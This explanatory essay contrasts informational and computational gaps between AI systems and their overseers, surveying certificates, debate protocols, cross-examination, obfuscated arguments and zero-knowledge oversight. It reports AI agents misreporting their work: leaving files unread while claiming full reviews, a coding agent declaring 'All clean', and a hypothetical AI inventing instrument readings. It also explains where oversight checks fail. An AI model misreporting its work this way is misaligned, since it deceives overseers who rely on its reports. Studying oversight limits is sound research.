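# Informational versus computational asymmetry between AI systems and their overseers

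## Two ways an AI can be ahead of its overseer

Overseeing an AI system means judging what it says or does so that someone can correct it, stop it or decide not to rely on it. The overseer may be a person, a group such as a safety team, or a weaker AI that people have more reason to trust. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) distinguishes control, which includes the capacity to start or stop an action directly, from oversight, in which the overseer observes what others do and may or may not step in afterwards. Oversight therefore depends heavily on what the overseer can see. Data & Society (2026), a research institute, studied the oversight of AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools rather than only answering questions, in a computational biology laboratory. Its requirements for oversight include adequate knowledge of the system, sufficient observation of its actions, control and timely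 intervention.

An overseer can fall behind an AI in two ways. In a computational asymmetry, both have the same facts, but the AI can work out answers that the overseer lacks the computing time to reach, whether that time is a person's hours of thought or a machine's running time. In an informational asymmetry, the AI has facts, context or observations that the overseer lacks.

### A factored number and a drug batch

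Suppose an AI says that 8,633 is not prime, meaning that it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. The overseer could check this by dividing by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3 and 5, and would find a factor on the twenty-fourth try. If the AI names the factors, 89 and 97, the overseer can confirm the answer with one multiplication, without trusting the AI or knowing how it found them. For a product of two primes hundreds of digits long, the search can be infeasible on any computer the overseer could afford, while the multiplication still takes a fraction of a second.

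The factors are a certificate: something supplied with an answer that is meant to make the answer easy to check.

An AI that runs the test equipment at a drug manufacturer might report that a batch is safe because the contaminant reading was 0.02 against a limit of 0.05. Anyone can confirm that 0.02 is less than 0.05. But if the instrument had shown 0.07 and the AI still reported 0.02, the overseer would make the same comparison and release the batch. The certificate depends on several premises, which are statements about the world that are taken as given. The instrument must have shown 0.02, it must have been working, and the test must have used a sample from this batch. The factors of 8,633 don't depend on such premises, because the overseer can redo all the arithmetic.

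Everyday reports from software agents have the same structure as the drug report. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) breaks the sentence "you have 3 emails from Alice about the deadline" into three claims. The agent must have called the email service, the service must have returned three results, and "about the deadline" must describe the emails' subject lines rather than a guess from their text. Each of these can be false while the others are true. A user could check by opening the mailbox, but people give the job to an agent to avoid doing that.

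The overseer has to take a premise on trust when they cannot check it against their evidence base, which is everything they can look up or observe without relying on the AI's word. If the laboratory instrument writes to a log that the AI cannot alter, and the overseer can open that log, the reading is part of the evidence base. If the overseer sees only a copy that the AI pasted into its report, the reading is outside it. The same report can therefore be fully checkable for a plant manager who can open the log and uncheckable for a regulator who cannot.

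### Two working tests

Two tests sort most cases. A case passes the computing-time test if the overseer could settle the matter with its present evidence and unlimited computing time, and it passes the added-fact test if one more fact or observation would settle the matter.

A gap is computational if unlimited computing time alone would close it, and informational if time would not close it but a further fact would. Unlimited time is enough to factor 8,633, so that gap is computational. The gap in the drug batch case is informational, because no calculation on the words of the report recovers what the instrument showed, but checking the instrument's log would settle the matter. The time test has to come first, because a further fact, such as "89 divides 8,633", would settle the factoring case too.

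Some questions fail both tests. Several facts may be missing, or people may disagree about what would count as an answer. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls tasks without clear evaluation criteria "fuzzy", such as deciding what a research paper implies, and contrasts them with "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem. More time or one more measurement may help with a fuzzy task without settling it.

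The board game Go is a clear example of a computational gap. Both players see the whole board and know the rules, but there are far too many possible continuations for anyone to examine. When the program AlphaGo played its thirty-seventh move in the second game against the Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016, professional commentators first took it for a mistake. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, uses the move to argue for a gap deeper than a lack of facts or time. He calls it asymmetric understanding, in which an AI may act on a picture of the world that people cannot translate into their own concepts. By the computing-time test the gap in Go is still computational, because everything that made the move good was already on the board, though asymmetric understanding may well describe how the commentators felt.

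*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways one party can come to know more than another. The first is to observe more. Astronomers had inferred Neptune's existence and rough position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but Johann Galle was the first to observe it, with a telescope in September 1846, and he corrected the calculated position by one degree. The second is to infer more from the same observations. In the paper's example, a drone streams its camera and LiDAR data (distance measurements made with laser pulses) to a human operator. The operator receives all the LiDAR points the drone does but can't interpret them, while the drone's AI has a good idea of the shapes around it.

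Friedl and colleagues attribute the drone's advantage to its having learned a better model of the world, and they explicitly leave extra computing power out of their analysis. Whether the operator could recover the shapes with unlimited time to study the points depends on how much of the AI's skill consists of facts it learned in training. The two tests do not always clearly separate those facts from the rest of its skill.

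### Three kinds of missing knowledge

Informational gaps differ in what is missing, and so in where an overseer might go to find it.

Whether an AI did the work it reports is, like the drug reading, a fact about a particular event. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files and compared their final reports with transcripts of everything they had done. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread, even though seeing a single line unique to a file counted as reading it. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or failed to disclose the gap.

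An overseer can face both gaps in the same review. The overseer could find out whether the files contain a defect by reading them, given enough hours, so that gap is computational. Rereading the fourteenth file would not reveal whether the AI opened it, but the transcript would, so that gap is informational. It therefore makes more sense to ask which gap applies to a given question than which gap separates a given AI from a given person.

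General facts learned in training are different. Suppose an AI reviews a cleaning schedule and objects that two of the products, one containing bleach and the other ammonia, give off a toxic gas when mixed. A supervisor who never learned this couldn't discover it by examining the bottles, but the fact isn't private to the AI, and a chemistry reference would supply it in a minute. A harder case is a regularity that the AI learned from many examples and that nobody has written down. The drone's reading of its laser points probably relies on such a regularity.

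The remaining kind is context, which is easy to overlook because the overseer may see the AI's whole output. For example, an overseer may see exactly which forty files an AI deleted, but not the conversation in which the user asked the AI to delete or keep them. Context also includes what other people have already found or made. A listener can hear every note of a melody that an AI presents as original and still not know that it copies an existing song.

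The AI often lacks information about what the human wants. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, models a human who privately knows what she wants and an AI that privately knows how good its proposed action is, perhaps because it has inspected a situation she cannot assess. The model has a region of avoidable harm, where the AI knows that the action is harmful and that a shutdown would help, but the human declines to check because of her prior expectations. Tong attributes this harm to the lack of credible communication between the two, neither of whom is short of computing time.

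### Different gaps, different remedies

More computing power does not help the drug inspector. A second AI that rechecks whether 0.02 is below 0.05 doesn't help either, and it may do some harm, because the report now carries two approvals of a number that nobody has confirmed. By contrast, a person stuck on whether 8,633 is prime needs time or a certificate, and a log of the AI's actions would not help.

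Even a capable overseer can need certificates, and certificates do not close every computational gap. *Informed oversight*, a page on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an AI that is rewarded for filling in part of a sudoku grid if that part belongs to some complete solution. The overseer may be the better solver and still be unable to tell whether it does, because the solutions the overseer finds may not match the part it was shown. The AI can settle the question by providing the full grid. In the page's other example, the overseer wants pictures of cats with no secret message hidden in the image data. Showing how to read a hidden message proves that it is there, but according to a comment on the page, no short proof shows that a picture has no hidden message.

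The remedy for an informational gap is access to the facts. United Nations University gives the example of a used car, whose history was largely hidden from buyers unless they commissioned an expert inspection or obtained reliable records. Similarly, the drug inspector can check the instrument's own log or have another laboratory test a retained sample. Sometimes one line of output is enough. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran a program to scan code for errors, cut the output to one line recording that the program had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and told the user "All clean." Printing that line next to the claim would have shown the user that it recorded a finished run, not an absence of errors. Brunnermeier is probably right that communication, monitoring and contracts reduce this ignorance without removing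 it, since each supplies some facts and leaves out others.

Experimenters can also create either an informational or a computational gap while keeping the other small. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had AI judges choose between two answers to a question with help from AIs that were usually stronger. On some tasks, the judge could not see the article containing the answer and had only a tool for checking that a quoted passage appeared in it. On others, the judge had the same materials as the stronger AIs and lacked only their skill. The classic theory of how a weak checker can verify a strong solver mostly concerns computational gaps.

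### Training on human feedback

The two gaps matter during training as well as afterwards, because developers shape many AI systems partly through human judgements of their output. The usual name for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the standard recipe, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes it, a language model produces two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. From many such choices the developers train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score. The difference between two scores corresponds to the chance that a person would prefer one answer to the other:

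$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a one-point lead about 73%, and a three-point lead about 95%. The developers then train the language model further so that its answers earn higher scores.

Human feedback is no longer the only training signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes human feedback as one component of later-stage training, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers. Factoring 8,633 would suit the latter well, since a program can multiply the proposed factors and assign the reward without human involvement.

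When people judge a model's work, their choices can reflect only what they saw and what they had time to work out. Bowkis and colleagues argue that on tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, training on those choices pushes a model towards work that appears correct to its judges, whether or not it is. Missing information can cause the same problem even when the judgement is sound. For example, a careful rater might compare two identically worded laboratory reports that both state a reading of 0.02, one from a real test and one invented. The rater has no grounds for preferring either, so the comparison gives the reward model no signal to score the honest report higher.

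## What complexity theory assumes the overseer can see

Complexity theory sorts problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. A method counts as feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. For some problems, such as factoring large numbers, nobody knows a polynomial-time way to find the answer, although a computer can check a proposed answer in polynomial time.

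The class NP makes this idea of easy checking exact. A yes-or-no problem belongs to NP if there is a relation $R(x, w)$ that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time and for which

$$\text{the answer on } x \text{ is yes} \iff R(x,w)=1 \text{ for some } w.$$

Here $x$ is the input and $w$ is the witness, which is complexity theory's name for a certificate. The witness can be at most polynomially longer than the input. The prover is the powerful party that supplies $w$, and the verifier is the limited party that evaluates $R$. If the question is whether 8,633 has a factor other than 1 and itself, then $x$ is 8,633, $w$ could be 89, and $R$ checks that 89 lies strictly between 1 and 8,633 and divides it. No $w$ passes this check when $x$ is prime, so the verifier doesn't need to trust the prover.

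The verifier holds all of $x$ before the prover sends anything, and the definition assumes that $x$ is accurate. Both conditions are easily met in the factoring case, because $x$ is the number to be factored. In the case of the drug batch, $x$ would have to include what the instrument actually showed.

### From one certificate to a debate

An interactive proof replaces the single certificate with an exchange of messages. The verifier may choose its questions at random. It must accept a true claim from an honest prover and, with high probability, reject a false claim whatever the prover replies. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that a polynomial-time verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE this way. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a game of Go with a limit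 on turns, since a computer can try the possible continuations one at a time, reusing the same memory.

Debate is an oversight method in which two AIs argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way of training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. If Alice argues for yes and Bob for no, Alice can win exactly when

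$$\exists a_1\, \forall b_1\, \exists a_2\, \forall b_2 \cdots \; H(q, a_1, b_1, a_2, b_2, \ldots) = 1.$$

In words, Alice has an opening statement $a_1$ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge $H$ sides with her on the question $q$. If Alice makes one statement and Bob makes none, the formula describes problems in NP. Irving and colleagues showed that with a polynomial number of rounds, debate covers all of PSPACE, meaning that for any problem in that class there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play by both debaters gives the right answer.

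Their example is counting primes, which also works on a small scale. Suppose Alice says that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She must also say how many are in each half, and she answers four in the first and three in the second. The first half does contain four (2, 3, 5 and 7), but the second contains only 11 and 13, so Bob points to the second half. Alice then claims one prime in 9–12 and two in 13–16. Bob points to 13–16, she claims one prime in each half of it, and Bob points to 15–16. She has to name a prime there and picks 15. The judge divides 15 by 3 and rules against her. The judge has added a few small numbers and tested one number for primality. For all the numbers of up to 100 binary digits, the game takes about 100 rounds, whereas testing every number would take about $10^{30}$ tests.

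Bob wins because he can always tell which half contains the false count. The theorem guarantees this by putting no limit on the debaters' computing power.

Irving and colleagues also considered questions too large for a person to read, such as one about a picture with ten billion pixels. The debaters could reveal small parts of the picture as they argue. This works only if they cannot falsify what they reveal. Irving and colleagues point out that two AIs cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody reveals the coin.

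### Cross-examination on four bits

The judge therefore needs query access to $x$, the ability to look up chosen parts of it, but does not have to read all of it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how many lookups are enough in *Debate is efficient with your time*. Their main tool is cross-examination, in which one debater writes out an entire calculation and the other points to a single wrong step.

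A circuit with three gates can compute the function $f = (x_1 \text{ AND } x_2) \text{ OR } (x_3 \text{ AND } x_4)$. AND gives 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and OR gives 1 if at least one is. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the correct answer is 1. Alice, who is dishonest this time, argues that it is 0 and writes down a value for every gate.

| Gate | What it computes | True value | Alice's value |
|---|---|---|---|
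| 1 | $x_1$ AND $x_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | $x_3$ AND $x_4$ | 1 | 0 |
| 3 (output) | gate 1 OR gate 2 | 1 | 0 |

Alice's output follows correctly from her first two values, so gate 2 is the only false step, and Bob points to it. The verifier looks up $x_3$ and $x_4$, finds that both are 1, and compares the gate's result with Alice's 0. Alice loses, and the verifier has not had to look at $x_1$ or $x_2$ or compute $f$. If Alice had given the true value for gate 2 and lied about gate 3 instead, Bob would have pointed to gate 3. If she had written only true values, her record would have ended in 1.

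The verifier reads two bits to learn which of the three gates Bob means, one bit for Alice's value and two for the gate's inputs. That makes five, one more than the whole input, so on a problem this small cross-examination is a waste of effort. It pays off as circuits grow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for a circuit of $s$ gates the verifier never needs more than

$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. For a circuit of about a million gates that comes to 20 + 3 = 23.

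They extend the result to every problem that debate with a polynomial-time judge can decide. This class is PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a fixed advice text of polynomial length for each input length, which the computer may consult. The judge's own reasoning at the end of a debate is a calculation, so one debater can write it out too and the other can point to an error. The judge then checks a single step instead of doing the whole calculation. PSPACE/poly therefore consists of exactly the functions that a verifier can decide with $O(\log n)$ lookups, meaning at most a constant multiple of $\log n$ for an input of $n$ bits.

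The paper's example is about 20 lookups for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. That figure is right for circuits about as large as their input. If the judge's calculation took a trillion gates, the square of the input length, the bound would be 43 lookups, which is still very few.

A verifier that makes only a few lookups may still need access to every bit of the input. If the answer depends on every bit, meaning that for each bit there is some case in which flipping it changes the answer, then the verifier must be able to reach all $n$ of them. A verifier that makes $\ell$ lookups, choosing each one based on what it has already read, can reach at most $2^\ell$ different places across all the debates it might judge, so it needs at least $\log_2 n$ lookups. Letting the verifier choose at random lowers this minimum by at most about three lookups.

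The four-bit example shows why the verifier must be able to look up every input bit. If the input changes from 1, 0, 1, 1 to 1, 0, 1, 0, the correct answer becomes 0. Alice's three zeros are now true, and if Bob still points to gate 2, he is the one lying. The two debates are then identical word for word, and the verifier can tell who is honest only by looking up $x_4$. On other inputs the deciding bit is $x_1$, $x_2$ or $x_3$, so the guarantee fails if the verifier cannot look up all four.

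The debaters also need to see the input. One sentence in the paper's definitions gives it to the verifier but not to the debaters. This looks like a slip, because the debaters' strategies throughout the paper depend on both of them seeing it.

### Human judgment as an oracle

A circuit is a fully specified calculation, but most of what people want from an AI isn't fully specified. Whether a contract clause is fair or a study has a serious flaw depends on human judgment, which nobody can write out as gates. Theorists represent this judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers any question in a single step without showing how it reached the answer.

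Shamir's theorem no longer holds after this change, because single-prover methods work on the code of the computation and a black box has no code to work on. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore uses competing provers. One prover, Alice, writes out every step of the work, including her prediction of what a human would say wherever the instructions call for judgment. The other, Bob, points to one step. If that step is a judgment, the verifier puts the question to a real person. The debate is "doubly-efficient" because the honest prover needs only slightly more time than doing the work would take, and the number of questions to people stays constant however long the work is.

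The paper's example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice excludes a study because it has a clear methodological flaw, and estimates that three quarters of people would agree. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters. The number of answers needed grows with $K^2$, where $K$ limits how much small shifts in raters' opinions can change the final result. This number is constant in the theorist's sense that it doesn't grow with the size of the problem, but it can still be large. Even with $K = 1$, the protocol as printed requires roughly 20 million answers to the disputed question.

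Brown-Cohen and colleagues' oracle provides not only opinions but also search results, observations from a camera or sensor, and the outputs of other software. The debaters and the verifier all have access to it. In the drug example, the verifier could ask the oracle what the instrument showed and would get the answer 0.07. The model thus treats the log as evidence available to the overseer, without requiring an explanation of how it became available.

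The model also treats the oracle's answers as true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit their theorems to work that a person could verify by reading the entire record, and they leave open what happens when the oracle is wrong about some questions. Irving later described models of debate as assuming that the full procedure, with every question put to a human, would give a safe answer if anyone could run it. Debate reaches that answer more efficiently but cannot improve on it. If the people consulted lack a relevant fact, both the full procedure and debate go wrong.

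*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) handles a black box with a single prover instead of competing ones, provided that the conclusion would stay the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers were wrong. The prover first commits to a list of all the questions and answers, using a cryptographic method that prevents later changes. The verifier then picks some of the questions at random and asks the oracle again. If the conclusion can tolerate 1% of the answers being wrong, the verifier makes 200 such checks. A prover who has falsified more than 1% of the list passes all of them at most about 13% of the time, and repeating the procedure lowers that figure. Some condition of this kind is necessary, because if the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check them all.

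The spot checks assume that the verifier can get the true answer to any question on the list. Chen and colleagues also assume that the verifier has a description of the computation and is merely too weak to carry it out. They leave as an open problem the case where the overseer does not know how to do the task at all.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which the argument is built step by step instead of being fixed in advance. Alice supports a claim with several smaller claims, Bob picks one of them, and Alice supports that one in turn, until they reach a claim that a human can judge directly. Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice lists 66 that she says do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 really do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her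 66. Even without knowing which ones, Bob has about a one in four chance of exposing her by picking one of the 66 at random. With ten independent picks, his chance would be about 95%.

If Alice had claimed only 50 of the 99, one false paper would overturn the majority, and Bob's chance could be as low as one in fifty. The protocol therefore lets Bob object that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice loses if he is right. With three layers of claims as solid as the 66 papers, Bob catches a false answer at least once in $4^3 = 64$ runs on average, whereas the full tree of claims could have $99^3 = 970{,}299$ endpoints. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better while treating human judgment as a black box.

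At the bottom of every such tree, a claim is defined as true exactly when the human oracle says it is. For the claim "this paper is correct and supports the assumption", this definition works only if the person can tell whether the paper is correct. A rater would probably approve a well-written paper based on invented measurements, and in the model that approval is correct by definition.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

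Debate can also fail when no facts are missing. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on trials in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, and they called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose Alice claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She says that it has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. Bob can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime, so he knows that one of these statements is false. He can't tell which without knowing which half contains a factor, and if he could work that out each time the range was split, he could factor the number. Instead he has to guess, and after several splits he is almost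 certain to end up in a range where Alice's statement is true.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this case would defeat a real debate, because Bob could explain to the judge why factoring is so much harder than testing for primality. Their physics arguments were harder to dismiss. A debater builds such an argument by adding many plausible subclaims, each with about an even chance of being true if the overall answer is wrong. The result looks much like a long, honest argument.

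This gap is computational, since unlimited time would close it. The 2018 theorem avoids the problem by giving the debaters unlimited computing power, which no real AI has. Doubly-efficient debate avoids it by making Alice write out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge, but that argument may be far too long to be practical.

In prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025 and revised in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Instead, he gives each of Alice's subclaims a probability, and Alice has to pick one where he is wrong and say whether he is too high or too low. Suppose she offers ten subclaims, exactly one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is most likely true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage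 points, and after another round of the same trick he is off by about one. Alice's reward is proportional to his error, so obfuscation gets her very little reward.

This can hurt an honest Alice, because Bob can give low probabilities to many of her subclaims, and a correct argument that needs all of them to hold may then fail. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires a stable argument. An argument is $\rho$-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. An argument that relies on a two-thirds majority of studies has $\rho = 4$, while a chain of 100 steps that must all be right has $\rho = 100$. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, so the condition limits its usefulness rather than its safety. The first version of the paper defined stability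 incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem that the revision repaired.

Li and colleagues' protocol handles the same class of stable arguments with a stronger guarantee, one that holds for each question, whereas prover-estimator debate protects against a dishonest prover only on average over many questions. Both protocols end by asking the human oracle, so neither gives the overseer any fact that the oracle lacks.

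### Is the AI's advantage computation or learned facts?

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computation than from having learned facts about the universe that people have not. If theorists have concentrated on the computational gap, they may therefore have focused on the smaller of the two gaps.

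Lechner and colleagues start from the extended Church–Turing thesis, the hypothesis that a standard idealized computer, or a quantum one, can simulate any physical computing device with at most a polynomial slowdown. If so, an AI can be at most polynomially faster than such a computer, because it too runs on a physical device. They conclude that no AI, however capable, is likely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as everything in NP, let alone those of PSPACE. If an AI seems to solve such a problem, it has probably learned something about the cases that actually occur. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It only has to handle sequences like those found in nature, not every conceivable one.

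The conclusion about NP-hard problems also assumes that even quantum computers cannot solve the worst cases in polynomial time. Most theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it. If it is true, the argument works well against the idea that real AIs resemble the all-powerful provers of the 2018 theorem. Irving and colleagues did not claim this resemblance. They called their complexity results analogies and said they did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

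The step from there to learned facts is weaker, because a polynomial gap can be enormous. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post on the theory behind doubly-efficient debate, uses the same thesis to argue that people could in principle follow anything an AI does, since human judgment is also a computation and the slowdown is at most polynomial. It acknowledges that the human version may still be far too long to write out. The overseer can therefore be far short of computing time even when no NP-hard problem is involved. If an AI takes a million steps and the version that people can judge takes the square of that, a person checking one step per second would need more than 30,000 years.

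AlphaFold is also a less clear example. If a protein's sequence and the laws of physics determine its shape, a long enough simulation could in principle replace what AlphaFold learned. That part of its advantage would then be computational by the computing-time test, even though it came from data. A system can learn facts that no calculation would supply, but it can also learn shortcuts through calculations that would otherwise take too long.

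How experts know things gives the claim better support. Barnes and Christiano distinguish step-by-step reasoning from learning by generalizing from data, and note that debate concentrates on the first. An expert can be rightly confident in an answer because of long experience, yet be unable to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* allows for this by giving the debaters a second oracle, which can answer questions that the human oracle cannot. But the post assumes that every such answer breaks down into steps people can judge. For a regularity that a model absorbed from millions of examples, those steps might amount to going through the examples again.

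Lechner and colleagues make a stronger argument about learning. The earlier theorems show that the honest debater has a winning strategy, but not whether training will find it. In Lechner and colleagues' model, the debaters do not know how the judge decides and must work it out from a series of verdicts, without seeing the true answers. They construct problems in which adversarial debaters never learn the right answers, although cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. They also show that wrong verdicts can multiply a learner's mistakes. For any number $d$ above 1, there are problems where the best learner makes $d$ mistakes if the judge is always right, but at least on the order of $d \times k$ if the judge is wrong $k$ times. Judges who lack relevant facts will give some wrong verdicts however carefully they reason.

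The argument also leaves out a large part of the informational gap. Lechner and colleagues write about general facts that an AI learns about the universe. The extended Church–Turing thesis has no bearing on facts about particular events, such as the instrument's reading of 0.07, which an AI observes during a task rather than learns in training.

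## Why a certificate does not help when its premises cannot be confirmed

A proof shows that its conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true. In the drug report, comparing 0.02 with 0.05 therefore confirms nothing about what the instrument showed.

### Two worlds that look the same

Consider two possible worlds. In one, the batch is clean and the instrument showed 0.02. In the other, the batch is contaminated and the instrument showed 0.07. The overseer cannot open the instrument's log. Four assumptions are then enough to show that no way of checking the report can give the right verdict in both worlds:

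1. The overseer's evidence base is the same in both worlds.
2. The AI can send the same report, certificate included, in both worlds.
3. The overseer's verdict depends only on the evidence base and the report.
4. The right verdict is to release the batch in the clean world and to hold it in the contaminated one.

The first three assumptions mean that the overseer reaches the same verdict in both worlds, and the fourth means that this verdict is wrong in one of them. Believing the report means releasing contaminated medicine in one world, and disbelieving it means throwing away good medicine in the other. Deciding at random doesn't fix this. If the overseer releases the batch with probability $p$, the chance of error is $1-p$ in the clean world and $p$ in the contaminated one. These add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

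None of the assumptions limits the overseer's computing time. With unlimited time, the overseer could list every possible world that fits the evidence, and both of these worlds would be on the list.

The argument does not apply to factoring because the AI cannot send the same message in both worlds. If 8,633 were prime, there would be no nontrivial factors to send. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) studies such messages in general, using a model in which a sender can be vague but cannot say anything false. Under that rule, the AI can send "the reading was below 0.05" in the clean world but not in the contaminated one. An overseer can enforce the rule for factors by multiplying them, but enforcing it for an instrument reading requires someone to look at the instrument.

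*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) models looking as an experiment that tells the judge the actual world is in a smaller set of possible worlds. Opening the log rules out one of the two worlds, but repeating the comparison of 0.02 with 0.05 doesn't rule out either.

The argument concerns what an AI can do, and a particular AI might never do it. The overseer therefore cannot have a guarantee that holds whatever the AI does, but may still have good reasons to trust the AI.

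### A molecule that has to stay secret

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) turns an argument of this form into a theorem. In one of its examples, a company's AI has designed a drug molecule. A possible business partner wants evidence that the molecule passes certain laboratory tests, but the company wants to keep the molecule's structure secret. A zero-knowledge proof would satisfy both, because it convinces the verifier that a claim is true while revealing nothing else.

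The simplified model is a table with one row for each possible molecule and one column for each test. Each entry is a random 0 or 1, and 0 means the molecule passes that test. The company claims that some row contains only zeros. Either party can request any entry, but must name the molecule to do so. With three tests and eight molecules, each row has a one in eight chance of being all zeros, so the chance that no row is all zeros is $(7/8)^8$, or about 34%.

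Suppose that no molecule passes every test. A dishonest company can pick a molecule's row at random, pretend that its entries are all zeros, and otherwise follow the honest procedure. It then sends the same messages an honest company would send if that row really were all zeros. The partner can expose the lie only by having that molecule tested. A protocol that reliably rejects false claims must therefore lead the partner to the molecule even when the company is honest, which reveals the company's secret.

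With eight molecules, the partner could test them all, but the theorem concerns tables with $2^m$ rows for $m$ tests, which soon become too large to search as $m$ grows. It holds even if the company and the partner can both compute for much longer than it takes to check one molecule's results. Adding an opponent who argues against the company does not help either. Chiesa and colleagues treat the opponent and the judge as a single verifier, which still has to learn the molecule.

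### How much a report should change the overseer's mind

An overseer usually starts with some idea of how likely a batch is to be safe. Suppose that 90% of batches are safe, that the AI always reports a safe batch as safe, and that it admits a share $a$ of contaminations. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a batch is safe when the AI says so is

$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{AI says safe}) = \frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1\,(1-a)}.$$

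If the AI says "safe" in every case, then $a = 0$ and the probability stays at 0.9, so the overseer learns nothing from the report. If the AI admits 80% of contaminations, the probability rises to $0.9/0.92$, or about 0.98. An overseer who thinks these two kinds of AI are equally likely should expect the AI to admit 40% of contaminations, which gives a probability of about 0.94.

The certificate does not appear in the formula. An AI that invents readings can easily attach "0.02 is below 0.05" to every report. All of the change comes from $a$, which describes the AI's reporting. The overseer must have learned $a$ from another source, perhaps from earlier batches whose logs someone opened.

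The same calculation applies when the overseer questions the AI before accepting its answer. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports simulations in which one language model defended an answer and a smaller one challenged it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the smaller model accepted 101 of 151 correct first answers and 7 of 47 incorrect ones without any change to the answer. Acceptance was therefore useful evidence, since it was about 4.5 times as likely for a correct answer. With the same pair of models on the harder Humanity's Last Exam, the smaller one ended up accepting 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the incorrect ones, so its acceptance gave an overseer no reason for more confidence in an answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smaller model may have lacked the knowledge or tools to check the difficult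 claims, though the simulations do not rule out other explanations.

### Two debaters and nothing to look up

Debate is supposed to improve on a single report because each side has a reason to expose the other's lies. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." This is true in their prime-counting game, where dividing by 3 is enough to refute the claim that 15 is prime. But when the judge cannot look anything up, a debater can accuse an honest opponent of lying as easily as a dishonest one, and the judge cannot check which accusation is true.

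The four-bit circuit, $(x_1 \text{ AND } x_2) \text{ OR } (x_3 \text{ AND } x_4)$, shows how this happens. Alice again argues for 0 on the input 1, 0, 1, 1, but this time the verifier cannot look up the bits, so she has to state them herself. She writes 1, 0, 1, 0. Both AND gates then give 0, the output is 0, and every step of her calculation is correct. Bob says that $x_4$ is 1. The verifier can recompute both versions but will find no mistake in either calculation.

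If the input had been 1, 0, 1, 0, Alice would have been telling the truth, but Bob could still have made the same objection. A verifier who always believes one of them about the input lets that one win on all 16 possible inputs.

More complicated rules do no better. The debate is a zero-sum game, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The debaters can make the same statements in every world, and if the verdict depends only on the transcript, the same statements lead to the same payoffs. The game is therefore the same in every world, and so is its value $v$, the probability that the side arguing for 1 wins when both play as well as they can. The verdict is right with probability $v$ when the answer is 1 and with probability $1-v$ when it is 0.

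The circuit outputs 1 on seven inputs and 0 on nine. If all 16 inputs are equally likely, the best possible debate of this kind always ends in a verdict of 0, which is right 9 times out of 16. The verifier could do as well by answering 0 without hearing the debaters.

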